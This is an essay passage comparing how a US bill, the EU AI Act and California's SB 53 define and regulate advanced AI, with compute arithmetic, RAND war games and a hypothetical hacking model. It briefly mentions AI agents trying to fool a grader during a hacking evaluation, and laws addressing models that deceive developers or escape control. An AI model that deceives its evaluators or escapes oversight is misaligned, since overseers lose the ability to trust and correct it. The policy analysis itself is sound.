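Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) drafted a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill quotes a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a year earlier. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

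The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a far higher standard than the Sanders–Casar bill's, which is matching people across a broad range of tasks. Someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill, because the bill would ban many systems that the statement's wording would allow. A newspaper that reported both as calls to "ban superintelligence" would hide this difference.

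The statement's brevity suits a campaign seeking signatures from people who disagree about much else, and misreading an open letter carries no legal penalty. But a legislator who copied its wording would have to settle what the signatories left open. "Broad scientific consensus" is as vague as "superintelligence", and the sceptical and concerned forecasters showed no sign of approaching a consensus. If the condition required them to agree, the prohibition might be permanent in practice.

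### Laws that count computation

The European Union and California have laws that regulate the most advanced models whether or not they are intelligent. The EU's law is called the Artificial Intelligence Act, but its duties for these models don't depend on a definition of intelligence. They apply to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and are heaviest for those with "systemic risk".

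A model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on factors such as its test results, autonomy and number of users. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

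A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model that it uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion such values, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and stays just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and crosses it.

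Two engineers with the same records will calculate nearly the same amount of training computation, even if one thinks the model understands language and the other thinks it is autocomplete. But that amount doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Sarma and colleagues describe such thresholds as fairly easy to administer but crude, since computation does not determine capability, companies can train to just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the figures. V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, was one of the best openly available models of its time, yet its main training used only a third of the computation in the EU's threshold. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of data, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

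The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch such cases. But it depends on how a model compares with "the most advanced" models, and that standard changes whenever a company releases a better one. A model could lose its high-impact status while remaining just as capable of causing harm. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed the fixed number of operations, though the Commission can revise that threshold.

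California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

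SB 53 comes closer than the EU's law to describing particular harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition includes most of the parts of a risk assessment, but developers have to supply the probabilities.

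The precise definition also excludes many harms. The theft of a hospital's records would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, and a thousand such thefts might not count as one incident. A model that slowly made lonely people worse off would not qualify either, however many it harmed. The EU's broader definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A regulator can apply that phrase to a harm nobody predicted, but a company will find it harder to know what the regulator expects.

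The two laws also differ on models that stay inside a company. The EU's duties depend on a company putting a model on the market, so they might not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Although California avoided "intelligence", its rules still leave room for arguments over wording. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents tried to fool a grader during an evaluation of their hacking. A lawyer for a company in that position could argue that the agents were in an evaluation, and a lawyer for the state could reply that nobody had designed it to elicit deception.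 Unlike a dispute over whether a model is really intelligent, this one can be settled by checking the test's instructions and design.

### Officials who have to act on a claim of AGI

Counting operations would not help a president whose advisers disagreed about how to respond when a company announced AGI. Sarma and colleagues cited RAND's war games on this situation as evidence that definitions change policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support after its system crossed a performance threshold that the company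 said represented AGI.

Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

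The exercises therefore support an indirect link between definitions and policy. Participants also disagreed about whether the company's technical claims were true, what was holding back progress, and whether falling behind China was worse than a threat to humanity. These disagreements would have remained even if everyone had used the same definition. Participants brought their own definitions, so a person who already favoured a race with China may have preferred one that made the race seem urgent. RAND did not set out to separate these explanations. In the project's newsletter, Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

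The participants' most useful request was for a government that could quickly find out what a new system could do and whether the advantage would last. An adviser who knew this would have less need to decide whether the company's threshold deserved the name "AGI". Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a January 2026 meeting, including two members of Congress, broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more capable and do not depend on one milestone, even though "AGI" is contested.

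### One system under three texts

Suppose a company with 40 employees and $30 million in annual revenue builds a model called Wren. The model has 50 billion adjustable values and uses all of them for each token. The company trains it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Wren is a mediocre general assistant, but it is extremely good at finding flaws in software and can break into a well-defended network after one instruction. Hospitals pay to have it attack their own systems so they can repair the flaws. A criminal who stole it could use it to attack a hundred hospitals in one night.

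| Text | Does it cover Wren? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, as a banned system | It can get round restrictions to hack into computers, and one precursor is enough |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Only if the Commission designates it | Training took less than $10^{25}$ operations |
| SB 53 | No | Training took less than $10^{26}$ operations, so Wren is not a frontier model |

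SB 53 would not apply even if Wren were capable of a cyberattack costing $2 billion, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. A larger company could exploit this by training several specialised models below the threshold instead of one large one. The EU could respond by designating Wren, but only after officials had noticed it, and they might conclude that Wren, a mediocre assistant, does not match the most advanced models. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover Wren immediately, but it would also criminalise hospitals that knew what Wren could do and used it to protect their patients.

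How broad a definition should be depends on what happens to the systems it covers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. A broad definition covers 19 of the dangerous systems and 300 harmless ones, while a narrow definition covers eight dangerous systems and ten harmless ones. The broad definition catches 11 more dangerous systems but also covers 290 more harmless ones. If every covered system must undergo a $50,000 test, testing the extra harmless systems costs $14.5 million, or about $1.3 million for each additional dangerous system caught. If every covered system is a $20 million product that must be destroyed, destroying the extra harmless ones costs $5.8 billion, or about $530 million for each additional dangerous system caught.

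By this reasoning, a broad definition works best with a cheap duty such as testing, and a ban needs a narrower definition. The Sanders–Casar bill attaches prison terms to a very broad definition, while SB 53 attaches fairly light duties to a narrow one. The sponsors could answer that $530 million is a small price if one of the 11 systems might otherwise disempower humanity. But a law could require a test of every system with a precursor characteristic and ban only those that failed. Wren's makers would have to show that they could prevent its theft, and the hospitals could keep using it in the meantime.
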